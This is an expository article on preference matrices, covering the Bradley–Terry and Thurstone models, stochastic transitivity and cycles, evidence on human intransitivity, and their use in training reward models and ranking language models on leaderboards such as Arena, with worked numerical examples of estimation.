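# Preference Matrices: Modelling Pairwise Human Preferences under Noise, Drift and Pooling across Users

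## What a preference matrix records

A preference matrix is a square table of choice probabilities. Each option has one row and one column, and the entry in row i and column j is the probability that a person choosing between i and j will choose i. Such tables can describe any set of comparisons that each have a winner and a loser, as in chess tournaments, taste tests and market research. They have recently become part of how developers train AI language models and how the public ranks those models. Statisticians have studied preference matrices for about a century, mostly using models in which a single number for each option determines the whole table.

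These tables are hard to interpret because a person's answers can vary and people differ from each other. An entry of 0.7 may mean that each person picks i seven times in ten, that seven people in ten always pick i and the other three never do, or that the rate of picking i fell from 0.9 to 0.5 over the year in which the answers were collected. The entry is an average over occasions, dates and people, so on its own it does not show which of these made the answers vary.

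### Building a table from counts

Take three options, A, B and C. Suppose that users (anyone whose comparisons enter the data, paid annotators included) compare each pair 300 times. They choose A over B 200 times, B over C 200 times, and A over C 240 times. Dividing each count by 300 gives the matrix:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.8 |
| **B** | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
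| **C** | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.5 |

The division gives only an estimate of the underlying probability. In *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) use the matrix to hold the underlying probabilities and treat the answers as noisy draws from it. The counts above match their probabilities exactly, which real counts rarely do.

If users must pick one of the two options, then P(i,j) + P(j,i) = 1. This complement rule lets us work out the lower half of the table from the upper half. A table of n options therefore needs only n(n−1)/2 separate numbers, which is three for three options and 4,950 for a hundred. Nobody compares an option with itself, so the diagonal is a matter of convention. Shah and colleagues set it to 1/2, the only value that satisfies the complement rule when i = j.

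Each row shows how one option fares against each of the others. The average of the row, leaving out the diagonal, is the option's Borda score, which is the probability that it beats an opponent chosen at random from the other options. A scores (0.667 + 0.8)/2 = 0.733, B scores 0.5 and C scores 0.267. Borda scores always average one half, because every win for one option is a loss for another. They also depend on which options are in the table. Without C, A's score would drop to 0.667 and B's to 0.333, even though nobody's opinion of A or B had changed.

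A is also the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other option with probability above one half, so every off-diagonal entry in its row is above 0.5. Some matrices have no such row. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, every option usually loses to another.

Real tables are usually less tidy. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) analyses a taste test of four versions of one product, using data that Otto Dykstra published in 1960. Tasters chose version 2 over version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, so the estimate of that entry is 0.8. Other pairs had only 54 to 63 comparisons, and nobody compared versions 3 and 4. Division gives no estimate for that last pair, so filling its cell requires an assumption about how the table's entries are related.

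### Why people compare and do not rate

Asking users to compare two items avoids the need for a rating scale. Bradley came to paired comparisons through the sensory testing of food, where flavour has no natural measuring scale. A taster who gives marks out of five has to invent a scale and hold it steady from one sample to the next, and one taster's four may be another's three. Comparisons also keep the number of samples small, which matters for taste and smell because the senses tire.

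Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that language model developers also commonly train on relative rankings, often keeping ratings as additional information. Some early projects asked annotators which of two responses they preferred and how strongly, on an eight-point scale, then reduced each answer to a win or loss before training. The alternative to collecting comparisons is often to have someone write a model answer, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

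A comparison contains no information about absolute quality. Lambert notes that the winning response is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. A preference matrix can therefore show that A beats everything else in the table, but not that A is good.

The reason for recording a probability rather than a verdict goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he considered people who compare weights, shades of grey or samples of handwriting. He noticed that the same observer gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions, and concluded that a person's internal response to an object fluctuates. In his model, the responses to each object follow a bell curve around a typical value, and on each occasion the observer reports which of the two objects produced the higher response.

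On this account, the observer's inconsistency is useful. The observer will often change their mind about which of two handwriting samples is better when the samples are nearly equal in quality, but rarely when they are very unequal, so the proportion of wins measures how far apart the samples are in quality. If the observer were perfectly consistent, every entry off the diagonal would be 0 or 1, and the table would give the order of the samples but not the distances between them.

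Thurstone's law originally applied to a single observer who judges each pair many times. Thurstone extended it to groups in which each person judges each pair once, and called this safe "if the group is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the sample.

### Strengths, scores and log-odds

Meanwhile the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had arrived at a different formula while studying chess tournaments. *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (Zermelo, 1929) deals with tournaments in which the players have not all met equally often, so that adding up wins would be unfair. *Introductory note to 1928 (= 1929)* (Glickman, 2013) describes how Zermelo gave every player an unknown strength, wrote the probability of each result in terms of those strengths, and looked for the strengths that made the actual results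 most probable.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the same formula in 1952 for experiments such as taste tests, and it now carries their names. Bradley himself credits Zermelo with having apparently been first, and adds that Lester Ford found it independently in 1957. In the Bradley–Terry model each option has a positive strength s, and

P(i,j) = s(i) / (s(i) + s(j)).

The table above follows from strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. A beats B with probability 4/(4+2) = 0.667, B beats C with probability 2/(2+1) = 0.667, and A beats C with probability 4/(4+1) = 0.8.

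In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula from his choice axiom. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) states the axiom as the principle that the relative likelihood of choosing one option over another does not depend on what else is on offer. It follows, according to Decision Science News's account of Luce's work, that the probability of choosing an option from a larger menu is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. Offered all three options at once, users would pick A four times in seven, B two times in seven and C once in seven, so A is still twice as popular as B, as it was when C was absent.

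Most modern work replaces the strength with its natural logarithm, u = ln s. This is the option's score, which other authors call its utility or, in AI, its reward. The scores of A, B and C are 1.386, 0.693 and 0. In terms of scores the formula becomes

P(i,j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(i) − u(j)))),

which is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. The function turns any difference, positive or negative, into a number between 0 and 1, and a difference of zero into one half. The same relation looks simplest when written in log-odds, the logarithm of P(i,j)/P(j,i). This is the form that Agresti (1992) uses:

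ln [P(i,j) / P(j,i)] = u(i) − u(j).

A beats B twice for every time it loses, so A's log-odds against B are ln 2 = 0.693. B's log-odds against C are also 0.693. A's log-odds against C are ln 4 = 1.386, the sum of the two.

This adding-up is the main restriction in the model. The entries for A against B and for B against C determine the entry for A against C, which here must be 0.8. If users had chosen A over C only 60% of the time, no set of scores would reproduce the table. In exchange, the model needs far fewer numbers. Fang and colleagues count n−1 free parameters instead of n(n−1)/2, or 99 instead of 4,950 for a hundred options.

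The saving also lets the model fill the empty cell in Dykstra's taste test. Bradley's fitted strengths for the four versions are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. They imply that version 2 should beat version 1 about 116 times in 140. It did so 112 times, and Bradley's test of fit gives no reason to doubt the model for these data. The same strengths put the probability that version 3 beats version 4 at 0.229/(0.229 + 0.143), or about 0.62, although no taster compared them.

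Thurstone's model has the same structure but uses the cumulative normal distribution in place of the logistic function. In practice the choice between the two models matters little. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.667 each, the simplest version of Thurstone's model gives A a 0.806 probability of beating C and Bradley–Terry gives 0.8, a difference too small for any ordinary experiment to detect.

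In both models only differences between scores matter. Adding 5 to every score leaves each difference, and so each probability, unchanged. In terms of strengths, 40, 20 and 10 give the same table as 4, 2 and 1. A score of 1.386 therefore means nothing by itself, and analysts have to fix the zero point by convention. Fang and colleagues mention two common choices, making the scores sum to zero or giving one chosen option a score of zero. Bradley makes the strengths sum to one.

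Many authors add one more number, the inverse temperature β, which multiplies every score difference:

P(i,j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(i) − u(j)))).

The name comes from physics, where higher temperature means more random motion. The higher β is, the more reliably users choose the option with the higher score. With the scores of A, B and C held fixed, it works out as follows:

| β | P(A,B) | P(A,C) |
|---|---|---|
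| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.586 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.941 |
| 5 | 0.970 | 0.999 |

At β = 0 users choose at random, and as β grows the entries approach 0 or 1. Analysts cannot estimate β from a single matrix, because doubling β has the same effect as doubling all the scores. Users with weak preferences who choose carefully can produce the same matrix as users with strong preferences who choose carelessly. Analysts therefore often set β to 1 and let the spread of the scores absorb it. The parameter is useful when they compare groups of users who share the same scores but differ in reliability.

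### Comparisons in the training and ranking of language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people prefer in comparisons. The options are responses to the same prompt. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset of such comparisons, a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources, and the user preferred the second answer. The possible prompts and responses are endless, so nobody could fill in the whole matrix. Developers instead fit a reward model, usually a language model modified to output a single score for a response to a given prompt. They adjust it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula, which means minimising the average penalty, −ln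 P(chosen, rejected), over the data. If the reward model scores one response 1.386 above another, the penalty is 0.22 if the user chose the higher-scoring response and 1.61 if the user chose the other. The finished reward model can score responses that no user has ever compared. Developers then train the language model itself to produce high-scoring responses, with a separate penalty for becoming too different from the model it was before this training.

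A public leaderboard uses the same formula, but its options are the language models themselves. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads responses from two models and votes for one of them or declares a tie. Counting a tie as half a win for each side preserves the complement rule. The votes give an estimate of the probability that one model's response beats another's, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns these estimates into one score per model, which the leaderboard can use to sort them. Fang and colleagues describe the scores as summaries of relative performance across prompts, and these summaries depend on the mix of prompts visitors send. Suppose one model beats a rival 80% of the time on programming questions and 40% on poetry. With equal numbers of each, its entry against that rival is 0.6. If four prompts in five are about programming, the entry for the same two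 models is 0.72.

### The assumption behind a single entry

Writing 0.8 in a cell treats every answer to that pair as a toss of the same biased coin. This assumes that the probability is the same whoever answers and whenever they do, and that the answers are independent, so that, given the probability, knowing one answer doesn't help predict the next. Bradley's calculations assume independent responses, and Shah and colleagues include the same condition in their definition of the data. Fang and colleagues add that the usual analysis also assumes that the choice of which pairs to compare doesn't depend on the options' strengths.

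If the assumption holds, an analyst can keep only the counts and discard names, dates and the order of the answers without losing any information about the matrix. But those details may be the only evidence that the assumption is false.

Mistakes can distort the entries in a preference matrix. When one user in ten clicks the wrong button, a true probability of 0.8 appears in the table as 0.74. Preferences can also change, and Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* says they do so both during and after labelling. If A beats C 90% of the time in spring and 70% in autumn, an entry of 0.8 is wrong for both seasons. When people differ in their preferences, each answer depends on who gave it, and several answers from one person partly repeat each other.

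Bradley and Terry's first paper includes a case in which two judges disagreed. The judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three different diets, and each judge compared every pair of diets five times. Out of a possible ten wins each, the diets got 1, 7 and 7 from the first judge and 7, 5 and 3 from the second, so the first diet was the first judge's clear last choice and the second judge's favourite. When the two judges' counts are added together, the diets have 8, 12 and 10 wins out of twenty, which is close enough to even that the pooled counts provide little sign of any difference between the diets.

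## Which patterns a preference matrix can hold

A preference matrix for ten options has 45 free entries. The Bradley–Terry model produces all of them from nine numbers, so it cannot reproduce most such matrices. Other models can fit more patterns but require estimating more numbers. Some can fit cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Whether such a model is needed depends on how people choose, and the evidence for cycles in human choice is weaker than some recent work on language models assumes.

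### The additivity test

Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C add up to the log-odds of A over C, because B's score cancels. Conversely, any table whose log-odds add up this way for every triple of options has Bradley–Terry scores. One such set of scores gives C zero and every other option its log-odds against C. By additivity, the differences between these scores reproduce all the remaining entries. With ten options, it is enough to check the 36 triples that include C, and 36 is also the difference between the table's 45 free entries and the model's 9 free scores.

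Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.6, and A beats C with probability 0.9. The log-odds are 0.405, 0.405 and 2.197. The first two add up to 0.811, which corresponds to a probability of 0.692, so no Bradley–Terry scores can fit all three probabilities. Thurstone's model can't fit them either, since it predicts 0.694 for A beating C.

The preferences in this table are coherent, since A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C by the widest margin. No set of scores fits them under the logistic function, but scores of 2, 1 and 0 would fit if we replaced that function with a curve that turns a difference of 1 into 0.6 and a difference of 2 into 0.9.

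With four options, some tables fit no set of scores, whatever curve converts score gaps into probabilities. In an example from Shah and colleagues, car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8 and car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8. A higher probability means a bigger gap in scores, so u(1) − u(2) is greater than u(3) − u(4). It follows that u(1) − u(3) is greater than u(2) − u(4), so car 1 must beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4. But in the example, car 1 beats car 3 with probability 7/8, while car 2 beats car 4 with probability 1.

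Ordinary buyers could produce these numbers. Suppose the four cars travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and that car 1 is the most comfortable and car 4 the least. Buyers always take the more economical car when the difference is at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise choose by comfort, with some randomness. Cars 2 and 4 differ by 12, so car 2 always wins. Cars 1 and 3 differ by 8, so buyers choose by comfort, and car 3 sometimes wins because of the randomness. A single score per car cannot describe this, because buyers decide some comparisons by fuel economy and others by comfort.

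### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Researchers who study choice have a traditional classification for tables that need not come from scores. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of a roundworm's choices between odours, sets it out. Suppose that A beats B and B beats C at least half the time. Then:

- weak stochastic transitivity requires that A beats C at least half the time;
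- moderate stochastic transitivity requires that A beats C at least as often as the smaller of the two other probabilities;
- strong stochastic transitivity requires that A beats C at least as often as the larger of them.

A table belongs to a class if all its triples meet the requirement. If P(A,B) is 0.6 and P(B,C) is 0.7, the conditions leave the following room for the third entry:

| Condition | Possible values of P(A,C) |
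|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.778 only |
| Strong transitivity | 0.7 to 1 |
| Moderate transitivity | 0.6 to 1 |
| Weak transitivity | 0.5 to 1 |
| None | 0 to 1 |

Each class in the table contains the ones above it. Models with one score per option and a curve of any shape form a class between Bradley–Terry and strong transitivity. The 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 table is strongly transitive but fails the additivity test. The preferences among the four cars are also strongly transitive, although no score model fits them.

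Strong transitivity means that a single ranking of the options holds against every opponent. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a proof by Tversky and Russo that it is equivalent to requiring that if X beats some option Z at least as often as Y does, then X also beats any other option at least as often as Y does. Weak transitivity requires much less. If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 55% of the time, weak transitivity holds and we can rank the options A, B, C. Strong transitivity fails because A beats C less often than it beats B, even though C ranks below B.

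### Models that allow cycles

*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2026) allows cycles by modelling the table of log-odds directly. The complement rule makes this table skew-symmetric, meaning that the entry for j against i is minus the entry for i against j. Without further restrictions, there would be one number to estimate for every pair. Lee and Chen therefore assume that the table has approximately low rank, meaning that it can be approximated by multiplying and adding a few numbers per option.

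The rank of a skew-symmetric table is always even, and Bradley–Terry is a special case of rank 2. For ten options, a general rank-2 table has 17 free parameters, a rank-4 table has 30, and a rank-10 table has 45, one for each pair of options. An analyst can choose how far to go beyond Bradley–Terry by setting the rank.

The General Preference Model applies the same idea to responses from language models. As Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, describe it, the model gives each response a vector v (a list of numbers) in place of a score. The log-odds of i over j are

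v(i)ᵀ W v(j),

where W is a skew-symmetric matrix. If each vector has two coordinates, x and y, the simplest version of this product is x(i)y(j) − y(i)x(j). Swapping i and j reverses its sign, so the complement rule holds automatically. If every option has y = 1, the product reduces to x(i) − x(j), which is Bradley–Terry with x as the score.

The model becomes cyclic when the vectors point in different directions around a circle. Put A at 0 degrees, B at 120 and C at 240, each with length one. Their coordinates are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). For A against B the product is 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866, and the logistic function turns log-odds of 0.866 into a probability of 0.704. B against C and C against A give the same result, because for vectors of length one the product is the sine of the angle from one to the next:

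| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.704 | 0.296 |
| **B** | 0.296 | 0.5 | 0.704 |
| **C** | 0.704 | 0.296 | 0.5 |

All three options have a Borda score of one half. A Bradley–Terry fit with equal numbers of comparisons would give them equal scores and predict 0.5 for every pair, as if users had no preferences.

The vectors have a weakness of their own. Suppose we want to add a fourth response, D, that beats all three. In two dimensions D beats only the options that lie less than 180 degrees ahead of it, and no half-circle contains A, B and C together. Adding dimensions solves this case, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions there is some cycle that leaves no room for an option that beats all its members. They therefore add a score to the vectors, so that the log-odds become

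r(i) − r(j) + v(i)ᵀ W v(j).

If D's score is 2 higher than the others' and the product stays between -1 and 1, D's log-odds against each of them are at least 1, so D beats each of them at least 73% of the time. A, B and C still beat one another in a circle.

On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, Huang and colleagues report that the combined model does better than both Bradley–Terry and the General Preference Model, with a gain of 1.23% when built on the small language model Gemma-2B-it. This is weak evidence that the underlying preferences are cyclic, because the cyclic part also fits failures of additivity. For example, the log-odds of the 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 table can be split into a part that comes from scores and a remainder whose rows each sum to zero. The scores 0.868, 0 and −0.868 give log-odds of 0.868, 0.868 and 1.735, while the actual values are 0.405, 0.405 and 2.197. The remainder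 is a cycle of strength 0.462 (B over A, C over B, A over C), although the table is strongly transitive and so contains no cycle.

### Shifting between rankings

A preference matrix can contain a cycle even if nobody has cyclic preferences at any moment. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the hypothetical example of a professor who always chooses the nearest meeting place on offer. She teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday, so her rankings of places A, B and C on those days are ABC, BCA and CAB. Over the term, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two times in three each. Her choices violate weak transitivity, even though each follows from a consistent ranking.

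There is a limit to how strong such a cycle can be. Whenever a ranking puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C. The share of occasions on which both of the first two hold is at least P(A,B) + P(B,C) − 1, so P(A,C) cannot be lower than that. Rearranged, this is the triangle inequality:

P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1.

Every mixture of strict rankings (rankings without ties) satisfies this inequality, whatever the proportions and whether the rankings belong to different people or to one person on different days. The professor's choices give 0.667 + 0.667 − 0.333 = 1, exactly the limit. The cycle from the three vectors gives 0.704 + 0.704 − 0.296 = 1.11, so no mixture of rankings can produce it. If the three steps of a cycle are equally strong, a mixture of rankings can produce probabilities of at most two thirds.

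The triangle inequality and weak transitivity rule out different tables. Regenwetter and colleagues describe another professor, who chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, and A over C 70% of the time. These choices satisfy weak transitivity, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which exceeds the triangle inequality's limit of 1, so they cannot come from shifting rankings. Moderate transitivity guarantees the inequality, because if P(A,C) is at least the smaller of P(A,B) and P(B,C), then P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) is at most the larger, which cannot exceed 1.

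For up to five options, a table that satisfies all its triangle inequalities always matches some mixture of strict rankings, but for six or more it may not. A match does not prove that people's preferences are transitive. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A half the time, and the reverse the other half, would produce a table where every entry is 0.5, which satisfies every condition above.

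### Do people choose in cycles?

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969), which used five gambles. Gamble a paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less but was slightly more likely to win, and the last, gamble e, paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. Participants saw the payoffs as numbers but the chances only as sectors of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose the higher payoff when two gambles were neighbours in the series, and the better chance when they were far apart. This rule resembles the car buyers' rule, but it produces a cycle because the two considerations favour opposite options.

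Tversky ran a preliminary session with 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose answers showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Six of the eight students broke weak transitivity in the predicted direction, and Tversky's statistical test rejected it for five. Tversky wanted to find out whether reliable cycles could be produced and under what conditions, and wrote that the experiments do not address whether human preferences are transitive in general.

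Regenwetter and colleagues count 110 studies published after 1985 that cite Tversky as having demonstrated violations of transitivity or of rational choice, even though Iverson and Falmagne had shown in 1985 that his test used the wrong statistical distribution. With the correct distribution, only one of the violations was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues also object to weak transitivity as a criterion, because someone like the professor can violate it without ever holding a cyclic preference. They use the triangle inequality instead.

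The student described above exceeds that limit. The student chose a over d 45% of the time, so the triple a, d, e gives 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15. The student chose a over e in 3 of 20 trials, and 6 would have satisfied the inequality for this triple. A gap of three choices could easily be due to chance, although a proper test has to consider all the triples together.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied such a test to 107 data sets from earlier studies, each pooling answers from many participants. Twelve fell outside the region that mixtures of rankings can reach, and four did so significantly at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about five significant results in 107 tests. The researchers put little weight on this result because some of the studies let participants see or revise their earlier choices, which makes the answers dependent on one another. The test also cannot detect a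 few people with cyclic preferences in a group where everyone else ranks the options consistently.

Data on individuals are more informative. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* describes a study that recorded 15 choices per pair among five items and tested the triangle inequalities on each person's choices. Even people with damage to a part of the brain involved in valuing options seemed to shift between rankings rather than choose in cycles. Ranyard and Taylor note in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that early replications of Tversky's gambles supported the original result, but later research cast doubt on it. *Risky decision making* lists three recent attempts that did not reproduce the pattern.

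Strong transitivity has less support than weak transitivity. According to *Boundedly rational expected utility theory*, a review by Rieskamp and colleagues found little evidence that people violate weak transitivity but plenty that they violate strong transitivity. Shah and colleagues are more favourable to strong transitivity, quoting a study by Ballinger and colleagues whose data rejected the score models it tested, while strong transitivity "usually survives scrutiny". Both accounts count against Bradley–Terry, because any table that violates strong transitivity also violates Bradley–Terry.

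Human choices therefore provide much stronger evidence against a single score per option than for cycles. Huang and colleagues nevertheless cite Tversky's experiment among their sources for the claim that human preferences often form cycles. Even a clear violation of transitivity could have several causes. *Testing Transitivity* lists random error, changing preferences, differences between individuals, and truly intransitive behaviour.

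### Games and language models

Much larger violations appear in data that do not record anyone's preferences. Lee and Chen fitted their model to professional matches of StarCraft II, a video game in which players choose among combat units with different strengths. In the version that predicted results best, more than 70% of triples of players violated stochastic transitivity.

Lee and Chen count a triple as violating strong transitivity whenever some player does better against the stronger of two opponents than against the weaker one. Their 70% can therefore include triples with a clear ranking, like the 60%, 60%, 55% example, as well as cycles. If the log-odds in a table were independent random numbers, equally likely to be positive or negative, 75% of triples would violate strong transitivity, and only a third of those would be cycles. By this measure, the fitted table is only slightly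 closer to a common order than a random one. But its entries are estimates of who wins a match, so they show that a contest between strategies can be far from transitive and are not evidence about what people prefer.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, studied choices made by language models themselves. They gave seven models 50 items in each of four tasks and had them choose between every pair. The tasks were to pick the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. They used four versions of each prompt and presented the items in both orders. They measured how far P(A,C) fell short of what strong transitivity requires, averaged over all triples, and compared this with the shortfall in data simulated from a model with a single score per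 item.

The shortfall was larger than noise could explain in nearly all cases, even when each combination of prompt and order was analysed separately. In one genuine cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The violations varied greatly in size. The typical shortfall beyond what noise would produce was 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas but only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

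Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model switches between several consistent orderings, much as the professor does. They tested this by fitting mixtures of Bradley–Terry models, which usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single set of scores did. On the factual tasks, the extra orderings seem to reflect confusion about particular items. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver near the top of the cities in some orderings and near the bottom in another.

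This explanation is incomplete. The fit used a single ordering for Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas and the equivalent of nearly four for GPT-OSS 20B, yet Gemma's excess shortfall was larger (0.033 compared with 0.026). A single set of Bradley–Terry scores cannot violate strong transitivity, so Gemma's violations must have some other source.

Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixture to human votes on the moral dilemmas. The fit produced three orderings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The ordering with the largest weight protected children and pregnant women, and the second protected law-abiding people of high status at the expense of children and pregnant women. The fit pools votes from many people, so it would give the same result whether each voter always followed one ordering or every voter switched between all three.

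## Estimating the matrix from a limited number of comparisons

The simplest estimate of an entry is the win fraction, which is the number of times users chose i over j divided by the number of times they compared the two. If the true probability is p and there are m independent answers, the standard error of this fraction (the typical size of its chance deviation from p) is √(p(1−p)/m). The fraction falls within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. For an entry near one half, a 95% margin of error of 0.05 therefore takes about 384 answers. The standard error is proportional to 1/√m, so a margin of 0.01 takes 25 times as many answers, about 9,600.

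Fewer answers are needed when one option is strongly preferred. At p = 0.9, 138 answers are enough for a margin of 0.05. In Dykstra's taste test, tasters chose version 2 over version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons. The margin is 0.066, so the true probability plausibly lies between 0.73 and 0.87. These margins account only for chance, not for mistaken answers, and they are too narrow if a few users gave most of the answers.

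The number of answers needed grows quickly with the number of options. Ten options form 45 pairs, and 384 answers for each pair come to 17,280. A hundred options would need about 1.9 million. Even with 384 answers per pair, about one entry in twenty would fall outside its margin of error by chance, or two or three of the 45 entries for ten options.

### How scores save data

Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons of A with C and of B with C also provide information about A against B, because the log-odds of A over B equal the log-odds of A over C plus those of C over B. This indirect estimate adds two uncertain numbers, so it has twice the variance of a direct estimate and provides half the information. With ten options, each pair has eight indirect estimates, one through each of the other options. Together they provide four times as much information as the direct comparisons, so the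 fit has five times as much information about each pair as the win fraction does.

If the options are about evenly matched, 77 answers per pair therefore give the same margin of 0.05. This reduces the total from 17,280 to about 3,460, or 384 answers for each of the model's nine free scores. For a hundred options, the total falls from 1.9 million to about 38,000.

Fang and colleagues list an Arena data set with 136,000 votes on 53 language models. If the votes were spread evenly, each pair would have 99, enough for a margin of about 0.10 on each win fraction. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model would reduce the margin to about 0.02, if that model is correct.

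### Fitting the scores step by step

The usual method is still Zermelo's, now called maximum likelihood: choose the strengths that make the recorded answers most probable. If w(i,j) is the number of times i beat j, the fit maximises

Σ w(i,j) ln [s(i) / (s(i) + s(j))],

where the sum runs over every ordered pair. At the maximum, each option's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won. Rearranging that condition gives the rule that Zermelo used:

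new s(i) = (total wins of i) / Σ [n(i,j) / (s(i) + s(j))],

where n(i,j) is the number of times users compared i and j, and the sum runs over i's opponents. We start with any positive strengths, apply the rule to every option, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Take the table of A, B and C with 300 comparisons per pair. A has 440 wins in total, B has 300 and C has 160. If all strengths start at 1, the first new value for A is 440/(300/2 + 300/2) = 1.467. The values for B and C are 1 and 0.533. Only ratios matter, so we can rescale after each round to keep C at 1:

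| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.75 | 1.88 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.04 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.76 | 2.03 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 2.01 | 1 |
| Limit | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Zermelo's rule can be slow on large data sets. Fang and colleagues describe a rule Newman published in 2023, which rearranges the same condition differently and usually converges much faster. It can fail to converge if the analyst updates all strengths at once and nearly all comparisons pair an option from one group with an option from another.

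### Which comparisons the fit needs

The comparisons form a graph in which each option is a point and a line joins any two options that users have compared. If this graph has two separate parts, adding 5 to every score in one part does not change the probability of any recorded answer. The data then contain no information about how the two parts compare, so the graph has to be connected.

A connected graph does not guarantee finite, unique scores. Suppose users compared option D only with C, and chose D all ten times. If D's score is 3 above C's, the probability of that record is 0.62. It rises to 0.94 for a difference of 5 and to 0.9995 for a difference of 10. A higher score always fits better, so D's maximum-likelihood score is infinite. The same happens to any group of options that never loses to an option outside it. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that finite and unique scores exist only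 if, however we divide the options into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other.

Analysts handle unbeaten options by regularisation, which penalises extreme scores or, in some versions, adds fictitious answers. Adding one fictitious win for each side turns D's record into 11 wins out of 12 and makes the score difference 2.40. Adding half a win for each side makes it 3.04. The data show that D is probably better than C, but the estimate of how much better depends largely on the penalty the analyst chooses.

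The graph can be sparse if the pairs are chosen at random. Fang and colleagues report proofs that, with n options, every score converges to its true value even when the share of pairs compared is on the order of (ln n)/n. For 1,000 options, that is about 3,450 of the 499,500 pairs, multiplied by some constant. With far fewer pairs, a random graph would usually split into disconnected parts.

Data for training reward models do not meet this condition. HH-RLHF, a public data set of this kind, has 160,000 comparisons of 320,000 responses, so each response typically appears in only one comparison, which is too few to estimate a separate score for each response. Fang and colleagues point out that the missing comparisons are not a problem when one shared function computes all the scores from the text, because fitting the function to one pair also changes its scores for responses in other pairs.

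### One answer per pair

How much can a single answer per pair reveal if we do not assume that scores exist? Shah and colleagues study n options where users compare every pair once. They write the observed table as

Y = P + W,

where Y contains ones and zeros, P is the true preference matrix and W is noise. For an entry of 0.8, the observed value is 1 with probability 0.8, which makes the noise +0.2, and 0 with probability 0.2, which makes it −0.8. The noise averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Using Y itself as the estimate would give an average squared error of up to 0.25 per entry, however many options there were.

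Strong transitivity allows a much better estimate because, once the options are in the right order, the entries rise steadily along each row and fall down each column. An estimator can then average neighbouring entries to cancel much of the noise. Shah and colleagues studied the smallest average squared error that any method can guarantee on the hardest matrix of a given class. For strongly transitive matrices, this error shrinks as 1/n, apart from a factor of at most (ln n)². It also shrinks as 1/n for models with one score per option and a known smooth curve, such as Bradley–Terry.

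This is surprising, since the transitive class is so much larger. It happens partly because having to find the right order adds little error. There are n! possible orders, but the logarithm of n! is about n ln n, which is small compared with the n(n−1)/2 answers. No method can do much better than 1/n, because even if we knew the order, the probability that each option beats the next one down could still be anything from 0.5 to 1, and we would have only one answer from which to estimate each of these probabilities.

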